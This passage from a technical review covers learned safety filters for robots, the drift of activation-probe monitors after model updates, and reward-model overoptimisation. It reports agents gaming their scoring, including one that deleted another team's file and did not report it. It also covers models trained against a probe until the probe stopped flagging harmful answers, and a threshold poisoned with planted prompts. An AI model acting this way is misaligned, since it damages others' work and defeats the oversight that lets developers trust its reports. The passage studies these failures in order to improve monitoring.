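UNISafe partly protects against this problem because it checks every predicted step and counts a single unfamiliar transition as a failure. It can therefore catch the jump even if everything after it looks familiar, whereas averaging the disagreement over the whole path could miss it. Neither method would help if the prediction drifted away gradually, without the networks disagreeing at any step.

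Some evidence is more favourable to such warning signals. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) tests three signals that need no labels on a larger and different type of world model, trained on 200 simulated tasks. One signal turns a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the latent state has changed. Another measures how much the prediction varies with the random noise the model starts from. All three tracked the real prediction error on 9,000 held-out sequences, after correction for the amount of movement in the scene. Errors were concentrated where training data were scarce, and the paper concludes that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue".

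Their result is compatible with the slippery car example. The held-out sequences came from the tasks the model had trained on, so the physics was the same. The training data contained no slippery ground, so the physics on the slippery patch was new, but the position and steering that the ensemble received as input were familiar. The held-out sequences were also only 24 frames long, about half the length of the predictions in *Biased Dreams*.

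### Adjusting the threshold from the filter's own mistakes

A robot can also wait to see what happens and learn from its errors. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) take this approach with a filter called ACoFi in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. They think UNISafe may be too cautious, because an unfamiliar area may be safe.

ACoFi checks the value function against itself. Before an action, the learned function Q(z, a) estimates how safe the robot will be if it takes action a. After the action, the robot encodes the new camera image and calculates a second estimate R from the safety Bellman equation, using the value of the latent state it has actually reached. The score is

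max( Q(z, a) − R, 0 )

If Q was 0.5 and R is 0.3, the score is 0.2. If R is 0.55, the outcome was better than predicted, so the score is 0. ACoFi calculates an error allowance, q, from past scores. It lets the task policy act only if Q exceeds the usual threshold by roughly q.

To choose q, the filter uses *adaptive conformal inference*. Ordinary conformal prediction sets a limit once, from held-out examples, while the adaptive version revises it after every step. The limit q_t is the value that a share 1 − α_t of the past scores did not exceed, and the program updates α_t by the rule

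α_(t+1) = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

Here α is the miss rate that the developer will accept, λ sets the size of each adjustment, and err_t is 1 if the latest score exceeded the limit q_t (a miss) and 0 otherwise. Huriot and colleagues used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 for one of their two simulated cars, and Cao and Bansal used the same values for their robot arms. With these settings, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which raises the limit, and a step without a miss raises α_t by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. If the first five steps were all misses, α_t would fall from 0.2 to zero and the limit would become infinite, so ACoFi would hand control to the safety policy.

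The rule comes with a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. After T steps, the actual miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

With the settings above, this bound is 17/T. After 100 steps, or about seven seconds at 15 decisions a second, the miss rate could be from 3% to 37%. After 1,000 steps, it must be within 1.7 percentage points of 20%. The guarantee is therefore more useful for a long drive than for a single quick movement, and it does not restrict when the misses occur.

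Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car that drives to a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The figures are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Filter | Steps with a learned value below zero | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.4 | 44 | 1.3 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 0.8 |

ACoFi clearly did better than a fixed threshold, and at α = 0.4 it did so without reaching fewer goals. But the middle column counts how often the learned value function rated the car's state as unsafe, not how often the car hit something. The filter uses the same value function, so errors in that function affect both the filter and the measure of its success. The guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call a "soft safety guarantee", has the same limit because it also concerns the learned value.

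On the slippery patch, this weakness led to a collision. Cao and Bansal report that ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up. The value function had learned from the world model's predictions at normal speed, and it rated each new state at least as safe as it had predicted, so the threshold did not rise.

Yet in Huriot and colleagues' tests, ACoFi performed better than a fixed threshold when a car's speed varied at random between zero and twice the trained speed. The margin functions may explain part of the difference. Huriot and colleagues trained their value function on the true distance to the nearest obstacle, which the simulator supplied, so an unexpectedly long step towards an obstacle should lower the value at once. Cao and Bansal used a margin learned from safe and failed images, which contains less information about distance.

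### Comparing predictions with what the camera shows

Cao and Bansal measure the world model's error directly. At each step, their filter compares the latent state ẑ that the world model predicted with the latent state z that the encoder computes once the new image arrives:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

On the slippery patch, this error rose sharply as soon as the car moved further than predicted. The filter feeds the errors into the same adaptive rule to obtain a limit q, and draws a ball of radius q around the next predicted latent state. It then searches the ball for the latent state with the lowest value V and uses that value to decide whether to intervene. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the predicted state has a value of 0.4. The plain filter allows the action, but the new filter overrides the action if the ball contains a state with a value of 0.1. When predictions are accurate, the ball is small,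 so the new filter behaves much like the plain one.

A very large ball would include latent states that match no possible scene, so the researchers cap its radius at q_max, which they calibrate on held-out recordings. The filter starts with the radius at q_max because it has no errors to learn from yet. On the slippery patch, the wider ball triggered the safety policy early enough for the car to avoid the obstacle.

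The researchers next simulated an arm that must put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. To make the world model less accurate, they changed the length of its time steps or gave it delayed images. UNISafe then had the fewest failures but often stalled, because the arm kept entering states that UNISafe classed as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain filter or ACoFi, though it left more tasks unfinished than before the changes.

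The paper's largest test used a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally succeeded and half failed, under three conditions. Each of the four filters had 40 replays per condition, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | Failed throws that the filters rescued |
|---|---|
| Like the training data | All four filters rescued a significant number |
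| Sudden, forceful throw | UNISafe and the new filter rescued many, the plain filter and ACoFi very few |
| Images delayed by ten steps | The best older filter rescued half as many as the new one |

UNISafe did well on forceful throws because the action was unlike anything in the recordings. Delayed images are harder for it because each image and each action looks normal, and only their combination is wrong. In the most closely examined run, UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold while the observed prediction error was high. Each condition had only 20 failed throws to rescue, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

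Searching the ball for the worst state slows the new filter to about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others. This was fast enough here, because the robot runs at 15 steps a second, which allows about 67 milliseconds per step.

Cao and Bansal also prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius of the ball, but the bound is weak with their settings for the real arm. It holds for at least 75% of new runs, and in those runs the error may exceed the radius on up to 45% of the steps, plus the 17/T from the adaptive rule. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter intervenes, because the calibration recordings may contain no rescue movements. The researchers state these limits, describe the method as reactive, and say that it gives no formal guarantee of safety.

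### Which wrong predictions are plausible

A ball in latent space extends equally far in every direction, but a small step in one direction may correspond to an impossible scene and a larger step in another to an ordinary one. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) trained filters to withstand the worst outcome within a set of possible next latent states, then compared them with the exact unsafe set for two simulated cars. When the set was a ball, the filter blocked 79% of the safe states for a car whose steering sometimes reversed at random, and missed 25% of the unsafe states for a car that random forces pushed off course. The ball had a fixed size and was used during training, so these figures don't carry over directly to Cao and Bansal's filter, which adjusts the radius as the robot moves.

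Seo and Bajcsy's own method, LUCID, replaces the ball with outcomes that stay close to the range the world model predicts, and it excludes latent states unlike those in the training data. For the same two cars, it blocked 4% and 2% of the safe states and missed 5% and 7% of the unsafe ones.

The original latent safety filter averages V over the predicted outcomes, and Nakamura and colleagues suggested using the worst of several samples instead. Seo and Bajcsy compared both approaches with LUCID, which searches for bad outcomes. In their simulated task, an arm tilts one block to slide another onto a third, with weight and friction varying between runs. The arm failed in 54% of runs both without a filter and with the original filter, 50% with the worst of ten samples, and 19% with LUCID. Ten samples from a space of about a thousand dimensions apparently miss most of the bad outcomes. On a real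 arm that serves a fried egg from a spatula, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

The method helps only if the real outcome lies within the range the calibration covers. A world model trained at a single speed would probably give almost no weight to a car moving 1.5 times as fast, so LUCID might do no better than UNISafe on the slippery patch.

### What each signal can detect

| Signal | What the filter compares | Detects | Can miss |
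|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (UNISafe) | Several predictions of the same step | Actions and states unlike the recordings | Changes in the world that leave the inputs looking familiar |
| Self-consistency (ACoFi) | The expected safety value and the value one step later | Surprises that lower the learned value | Errors that the value function has learned from the world model |
| Mismatch with observation (Cao and Bansal) | The predicted latent state and the encoded new image | Changes that alter the encoded image | Harm that comes with the first surprise |

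Disagreement is the only signal available before the robot acts. It can stop an arm from trying a strange movement even once, which matters when the first mistake could break something. The other two signals are available only after the robot has taken at least one step. That was soon enough for the car, which crossed part of the slippery patch before it reached the obstacle, but it would be too late if the patch began at the edge of a cliff. Disagreement and observed error fail in different situations, so a robot could reasonably use both, though it would be interrupted more often.

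The measured mismatch between prediction and observation also depends on the encoder, which in Cao and Bansal's system computes z from both the new image and the prediction ẑ. If the encoder relies heavily on the prediction, the measured error could be smaller than the real one. If the image doesn't show the danger, there may be no error to measure. A world model with only a colour camera could correctly predict the next image of the wax on its hotplate while the wax passed 72°C, even in familiar surroundings and with a steady safety value.

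## What happens when the underlying model is updated

After training a safety constraint on a model, developers often compress the model to make it cheaper to run, train it on new examples, or replace it with the next release. The same input then produces different activations, a change called *representation drift*, but a probe keeps its old weights and threshold. Unlike a change in what users write or in how a robot's surroundings behave, drift can cause errors on inputs that the constraint used to classify correctly.

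### A small shift in two dimensions

Suppose a model computes two activations per prompt. A probe doubles the first, adds the second, and raises an alarm if the total is above 5. An update then adds 0.5 to every prompt's first activation and 0.2 to its second, so every total rises by 1.2.

| Prompt | h₁, h₂ before | Total | h₁, h₂ after | Total | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | 0, 1 | 1.0 | 0.5, 1.2 | 2.2 | Passed |
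| Harmless B | 1, 1 | 3.0 | 1.5, 1.2 | 4.2 | Passed |
| Harmless C | 1, 2 | 4.0 | 1.5, 2.2 | 5.2 | Flagged, wrongly |
| Harmless D | 2, 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5, 0.7 | 5.7 | Flagged, wrongly |
| Harmful E | 2, 2 | 6.0 | 2.5, 2.2 | 7.2 | Flagged |
| Harmful F | 3, 1 | 7.0 | 3.5, 1.2 | 8.2 | Flagged |

The harmful prompts still have the highest totals, so AUROC stays at 1, but the probe now flags half of the harmless prompts. If the update had subtracted the same amounts, E's total would have fallen to 4.8 and the probe would have missed E. An update that added 1 to h₁ and subtracted 2 from h₂ would have moved the activations about four times as far without changing any totals, because the two changes cancel out under the probe's weights.

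*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports on a model trained against a frozen probe. The probe's scores for harmful and harmless answers both fell until it flagged no harmful answers, although a new probe could still have separated the two groups.

The damage also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and 1% of them exceed the threshold. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the false positive rate rises about ninefold, to 9%. If 5% had exceeded the threshold before the update, the rate would rise about fivefold, to 26%.

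### A collapse under artificial noise

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the activations that two Qwen models computed for 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic. To imitate model updates, they then added noise to the test activations and left the classifier unchanged. At a noise setting of 0.02, AUROC fell from 0.85 to chance level, about 0.5.

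The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 80%. Noise can push a score far onto the wrong side of the boundary, where confidence is high. A developer who monitored only confidence would get little warning of these errors.

The paper describes the noise as about 2% of an activation vector's length, or a rotation of about 1°, but its formula implies much more. Each vector has a length of 1 and contains at least 896 numbers, and the formula adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every number. For 896 numbers, the combined noise has a length of about √896 × 0.02, or 0.6, which would turn the vector by about 31°.

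Real updates can turn activations about as far with little effect on probe performance. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. Tsatsos then applied the unchanged probes to two successors of each model, the developer's chat model and a model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek's training, called *distillation*, turned the activations for individual prompts by roughly 16° to 38°. Yet across all eight successors, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set.

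The size of the drift does not reliably predict the damage. Random noise moves two similar prompts in unrelated directions, which can erase the difference between harmful and harmless ones, while further training can move similar prompts together and preserve that difference. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not resemble a real update, and they list the size of real drift as an open question.

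Two of their other findings are also uncertain. They report a similar collapse after adding the same small vector to every test case, but that should change all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and barely affect AUROC. They also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic text harder to separate from harmless text, but the two models they compared differ in size as well as training, so the experiment can't show which difference explains the result.

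### Rounding errors without an update

Activations can change slightly even if nobody updates the model. A chip rounds the result of each calculation, and the rounding depends on the number format and on how many texts the chip processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on 768 probes in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes recognised spam or classified film reviews as positive or negative. In a common 16-bit format, changing the number of texts processed together typically moved the activations by 0.5% to 1.3% of their length.

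At the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts differed between two runs. The rate rose as the models wrote their answers, because a rounding error sometimes changed a word, which then changed the text that followed. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed. The rate was 12.9% where the two runs had produced different text and 0.15% where the text matched at every position checked.

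Accuracy changed by only about 0.3 percentage points at that token because most of the changes cancelled out. Developers checking a monitor's stability should therefore compare its verdicts from before and after the update case by case.

The change Khatri studied was much smaller than the one Sahoo and colleagues studied, which may explain why Khatri found almost no effect and they found a collapse. Khatri's figure of about 1% is for the whole vector. Sahoo and colleagues' 2% applies to each number in the vector, which is equivalent to about 60% on Khatri's scale. Khatri's tasks were also easier than most safety monitoring. A probe that must separate similar requests at a low false positive rate has more cases near its threshold, and Khatri expects such a probe to be more sensitive.

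### Compression and further training

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) compares two kinds of routine update. *Quantisation* stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. *Fine-tuning* trains the model on new examples. Duan fine-tuned with *LoRA*, a low-compute method that adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights, and *QLoRA*, which does the same to a quantised model.

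Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks, at six layers with five training runs each, and applied them unchanged to the updated models. This gave 2,520 comparisons, but from only 21 combinations of model and update.

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all types | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
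| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation is meant to keep the model's behaviour the same, which may explain why it left the probes mostly intact. The two LoRA rows cover the same updates run in two different ways, so they confirm that the training damaged the probes but aren't independent evidence.

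Results varied almost as much across the four monitors as across the updates. The next table pools all the updates, including quantisation. Its third column gives the change in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Monitor | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
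| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
| Requests to refuse | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |

The high-stakes probes lost little AUROC but the most recall. At a 1% false positive rate, the threshold is at the extreme end of the score range, where a small change in scores can greatly change recall. The personal-information probes degraded most, perhaps partly because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions changed how the models handled personal information.

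The updates usually had not erased the information the probes needed. Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 of the comparisons, and the retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

### False alarms at the deployed threshold

Duan did not measure how often a probe with its old threshold would raise false alarms after an update. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, did this for 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and gave the same prompts to the old and new models. Two updates appeared with two datasets each, which made 18 comparisons. Six of them show the range:

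| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, a later training step | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
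| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. The table gives the ratio as 17 rather than about 15 because the researchers averaged the ratios from 1,000 random divisions of the prompts. A developer who checked only AUROC would have seen it fall by 0.006 and probably concluded that the probe still worked.

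Shire and Kim say a monitor *fails closed* if its false positive rate at least doubles, and *fails open* if the rate falls by at least half. Ten of the 18 comparisons failed closed. One failed open (the last row), and its probe went from catching three-quarters of the harmful prompts to catching about a third. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and none of the 18 probes would have counted as damaged under Duan's criteria.

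Eight of the ten cases that failed closed came from the first phase of the study, in which most updates turned a base model into a chat model. The chat models in that phase received plain text without the markers that normally surround a user's message, which may have caused part of the damage. The results therefore don't show that turning a base model into a chat model is the most harmful kind of update. Only one case failed open, which is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

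To find out what changes the scores, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on different kinds of data. After 25 training steps on general instructions, the false positive rate was at most 1.6 times its target, even at the worst layer. After the same number of steps on safety data, it reached 21 times its target. Both figures come from a single training run. Safety training seemed to move harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful, so an update that makes a model safer could also cause its monitor to flag many more harmless prompts.

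### Why AUROC fell in one study and held in another

The choice of measure explains why there could be so many false alarms even though AUROC was unchanged. It doesn't explain why AUROC often fell in Duan's study but hardly changed in the other two. Those two studies also tested substantial changes in training, so the size of the update probably doesn't explain the difference.

The choice of monitor probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, which contains harmless questions and dangerous ones that use the same alarming words. Duan also used XSTest for the refusal monitor, the most stable of the four. The two studies agree fairly well on that task.

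The choice of layer also affects the results. Duan pooled results from six fixed layers, while the other studies mainly report results from layers that had worked well before the update. When Shire and Kim looked at other layers, they found falls in AUROC of up to 0.11. They also cite *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), which also used XSTest and reports average falls of 0.05 to 0.10 across layers after LoRA fine-tuning. These falls are consistent with layer choice explaining why the studies' results differ, but the studies also differ in their models, training data and treatment of tokens. Shire and Kim say they can't tell which difference is responsible.

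Duan's study gives developers the clearest comparison because it tested fine-tuning and quantisation on the same models and probes. Fine-tuning did far more damage. However, Duan did not use a frozen threshold, so a quantised model could still produce more false alarms than before.

### Repairing a frozen probe

| Remedy | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measure false positives again | Stored harmless prompts | A fall in recall may go unnoticed |
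| Re-set the threshold | The same prompts, protected from tampering | The probe may separate cases less well than before |
| Realign the activations | Unlabelled prompts and both versions of the model | The old threshold may not suit the realigned scores |
| Retrain the probe | Labelled examples and a new threshold | Old labels may not fit the new model's behaviour |
| Use shared reference examples | A new type of probe and one pass through each new model | Some probes fail on the new model |

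The first check takes little effort. The developer runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counts how many exceed the threshold. Shire and Kim also tried a version that estimates the false positive rate from the average and spread of the scores. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this version detected 92% of the damaged cases and correctly cleared 90% of the others, while a check based on Duan's AUROC criteria detected 2% of the damaged cases.

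Testing the probe on harmless prompts doesn't directly measure how many harmful ones it now misses. In the Mistral update that failed open, this check would have revealed the problem through a sharp fall in false positives. It would have found nothing if only the representations of harmful prompts had shifted, so a developer also needs a set of labelled harmful prompts.

If the false positive rate has changed, the developer can use the stored prompts to choose a new threshold. In the two-dimensional example, raising it from 5 to 6.2 would repair the probe completely. In Shire and Kim's first phase, changing the threshold brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons. However, a new threshold doesn't always restore recall. In the first row of the table above, recall was 40% before the update and 35% after the repair.

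The stored prompts must resemble those the monitor will receive, and nobody else should be able to change them. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% false-alarm target, the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the harmless prompts with harmful ones that scored very high. These ten used up all the permitted false alarms, so the new threshold was above the score of every harmless prompt. The probe then caught no more than 1.7% of harmful prompts.

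*Realignment* changes the activations instead of the threshold. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that converts the new activations h′ into approximations of the old ones. The probe's score becomes σ(θ · Ah′), with the original weights θ. Duan tested this on 216 comparisons, and it succeeded in all 111 that needed repair. However, the criterion for success was lenient, since the probe only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or reach 0.70. The average results were better than this minimum, and the personal-information probes returned almost to their original AUROC of 0.855.

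Shire and Kim found that realignment was less reliable at the old threshold. With one common way of fitting the matrix, the false positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a method that allows only rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13 cases. A matrix that reproduces typical activations well may still distort the extreme scores near a 1% threshold, so a developer who realigns a probe also needs to check its false positive rate.

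Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every update. The work required depends on what the labels describe. If they record whether a user's request is harmful, they remain valid, and the developer only has to run the old prompts through the new model. If they describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether an answer is deceptive, someone has to label the new model's answers, because it may behave differently. Duan also trained a program to predict which monitors an update is likely to damage. A developer with many monitors could use it to decide which to check first.

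Bakker and Louizos try to avoid the problem with a different kind of probe. They describe each input by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed examples, called *anchors*. These angles would stay the same if an update rotated all the activations together. A new model only has to process the anchors once, and nobody has to label them. After LoRA and QLoRA fine-tuning, these probes kept more of their performance than ordinary ones.

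The method can also transfer a probe between unrelated models, though less reliably. On two datasets of harmful answers, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 and from 0.875 to 0.836 when the probe came from another model. The losses were larger at low false positive rates. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred probe for correct answers to mathematics problems performed close to chance, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.785.

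### Watching the scores in use

A developer can also look for changes in live traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. The monitor uses the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, which is the largest difference between the two sets in the share of scores below any given value. If 90% of the earlier scores were below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a limit set on normal traffic.

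Leong tested a monitor on four text-based safety classifiers. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to a different kind, such as jailbreak attempts or paraphrased harmful requests. In 87% of 800 runs, the monitor detected the change and raised no false alarm on a matching stream that had no change. With a window of 100 scores, it needed about 40 prompts on average to detect the change.

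These streams changed much more abruptly than most live traffic would, because nearly all the prompts after the switch were harmful. On a more varied mixture of ordinary traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong calibrated the monitor on similar traffic. The alarm also doesn't indicate whether the classifier has become less accurate.

Leong tried to adjust the classifier automatically after an alarm, using a form of conformal prediction that gives more weight to old examples resembling the new traffic. For three of the four classifiers, the program separated old and new examples so easily that it gave every old example the same minimum weight, which left the adjustment with no useful information about the new traffic. Reducing the data to 32 dimensions helped with one of the five kinds of shift, but Leong did not test it on the others.

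Leong changed only the inputs, whereas Shire and Kim applied the same statistic to stored harmless prompts before and after model updates. It detected 97% of the damaging updates but wrongly flagged almost half of the harmless ones, because it responds to any change in the scores, even far from the threshold. Before releasing a planned update, the developer can get a more specific answer by counting false positives on stored prompts. Live monitoring is more useful for unannounced changes, but an alarm may mean only that different people have started using the service.

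## Reward models and optimisation against a learned constraint

Model updates damage a learned constraint by accident, but optimisation damages it more systematically, because a search for high scores tends to find the inputs on which the score is wrong. Training a language model to maximise a reward is such a search. When the model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

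### Reward hacking in current models

Current models differ widely in how often they game their scoring. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

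A low rate on one set of tasks may not carry over to harder ones. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, including Linux. Developers usually reward a model on such tasks if its solution passes hidden tests. Nearly every model tried to find an existing solution instead of working one out, even though Gui had removed the solutions from the environment. Such attempts were rare on easy problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers. That is plausible, but Gui observed only the finished models, not their training. The experiment also didn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, so its results don't contradict the tracker.

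*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety evaluations, advises against pooling such rates because they depend on the tasks and on the software around the model. It cites a comparison within one model family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases on a tool-use benchmark and a sibling model with additional reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. This suggests that training for reward encourages the behaviour, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

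In these coding tasks, the reward comes from a test program that somebody wrote. A reward model has a further weakness because its score is learned from examples.

### From comparisons to a score

The rule that links a reward model's scores for two answers, r₁ and r₂, to a judge's preference is called the *Bradley-Terry formula*:

P(first answer preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

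If the two answers score 2 and 1, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of winning. Training minimises the loss

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l the score of the other. If the judge preferred the answer with a score of 2, the loss is 0.31. If the judge preferred the other one, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, which is why the scores have no built-in threshold.

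Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, found a way to add one. Their annotators ranked answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each answer safe or harmful after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The other labels trained a *cost model*, whose score C is higher for more harmful answers. Its loss has the same pairwise term as before, plus a term for each individual answer:

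−log σ(s · C)

Here s is 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. A harmful answer adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2, but 1.31 if its cost is −1. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and the costs of safe ones below it, so zero becomes the threshold. The margin function is l = −C.

The researchers wanted to maximise the average reward while keeping C at or below zero for every answer. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a rule on every possible answer, so they settled for a condition on the average:

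average of C + m ≤ 0

where m is a safety margin that the developer chooses. An average can hide serious failures. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies the condition for any m up to 0.8.

To enforce the condition, the training program maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. It raises the weight λ while the average cost is too high and lowers it once the condition holds. In the team's tests, adjusting λ this way balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed weights. After three rounds of training, people labelled 2.5% of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model, as harmful, down from 53%.

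The team also tried using a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, and it reduced harm much less. The robot filters had a similar problem, since a score trained only to separate two labels contains little information about which of two safe actions is safer. The cost model gets that information from the rankings.

Later methods set stricter conditions than a limit on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one method that requires the constraint to hold with high confidence and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both could expose the one very harmful answer among ten, but only if the cost model gives that answer a high cost.

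### Why a high score selects for errors

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a reward can favour a bad answer. A model responds to a prompt with a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time, and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. If only the bad answer has this feature, with a value of 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the bad answer scores highest.

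On ordinary output, this reward model looks good. Its correlation with true quality is 0.82, and if someone draws two different answers at random, it ranks them correctly 92% of the time. But best-of-n sampling selects the bad answer whenever it appears among the n candidates:

| Answers written, n | Chance of selecting the bad answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
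| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Selecting from a few candidates helps, because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Selecting from 100 gives a far worse result than no selection. The reward model is the same in the first row and the last, but its one error affects the result more often when there are more candidates.

Random noise in the scores would do less damage. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average, because error accounts for half of the difference. The score overstates the answer's quality, but a higher score still predicts a better answer. For quality to fall, the errors must grow as the search moves away from answers like those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were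 usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Optimising a robot's safety policy puts the same kind of pressure on a learned score. The policy that left a vehicle on a hot plate, where the classifier could not recognise overheating, exploited an error in that score. A policy also exploits such an error when it plans an escape through an obstacle because the world model mispredicts the result.

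### Measuring the rise and fall

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires measuring true quality many thousands of times, which is too expensive with human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, whose scores defined true quality. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

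They measured the amount of optimisation with the *KL divergence*, which describes how far the optimised model's choice of answers has moved from the original model's. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. If the new model always gives an answer that the old one gave 1% of the time, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, a formula gives it directly:

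KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The researchers defined d as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the gain R in the gold score followed

R = d(a − b d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(a − b log d)

The constant a determines how fast quality rises at first, and b determines how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The table shows results from the best-of-n formula with a = 1 and b = 0.3. These values are illustrative and don't describe any particular reward model.

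| n | KL | d | True reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
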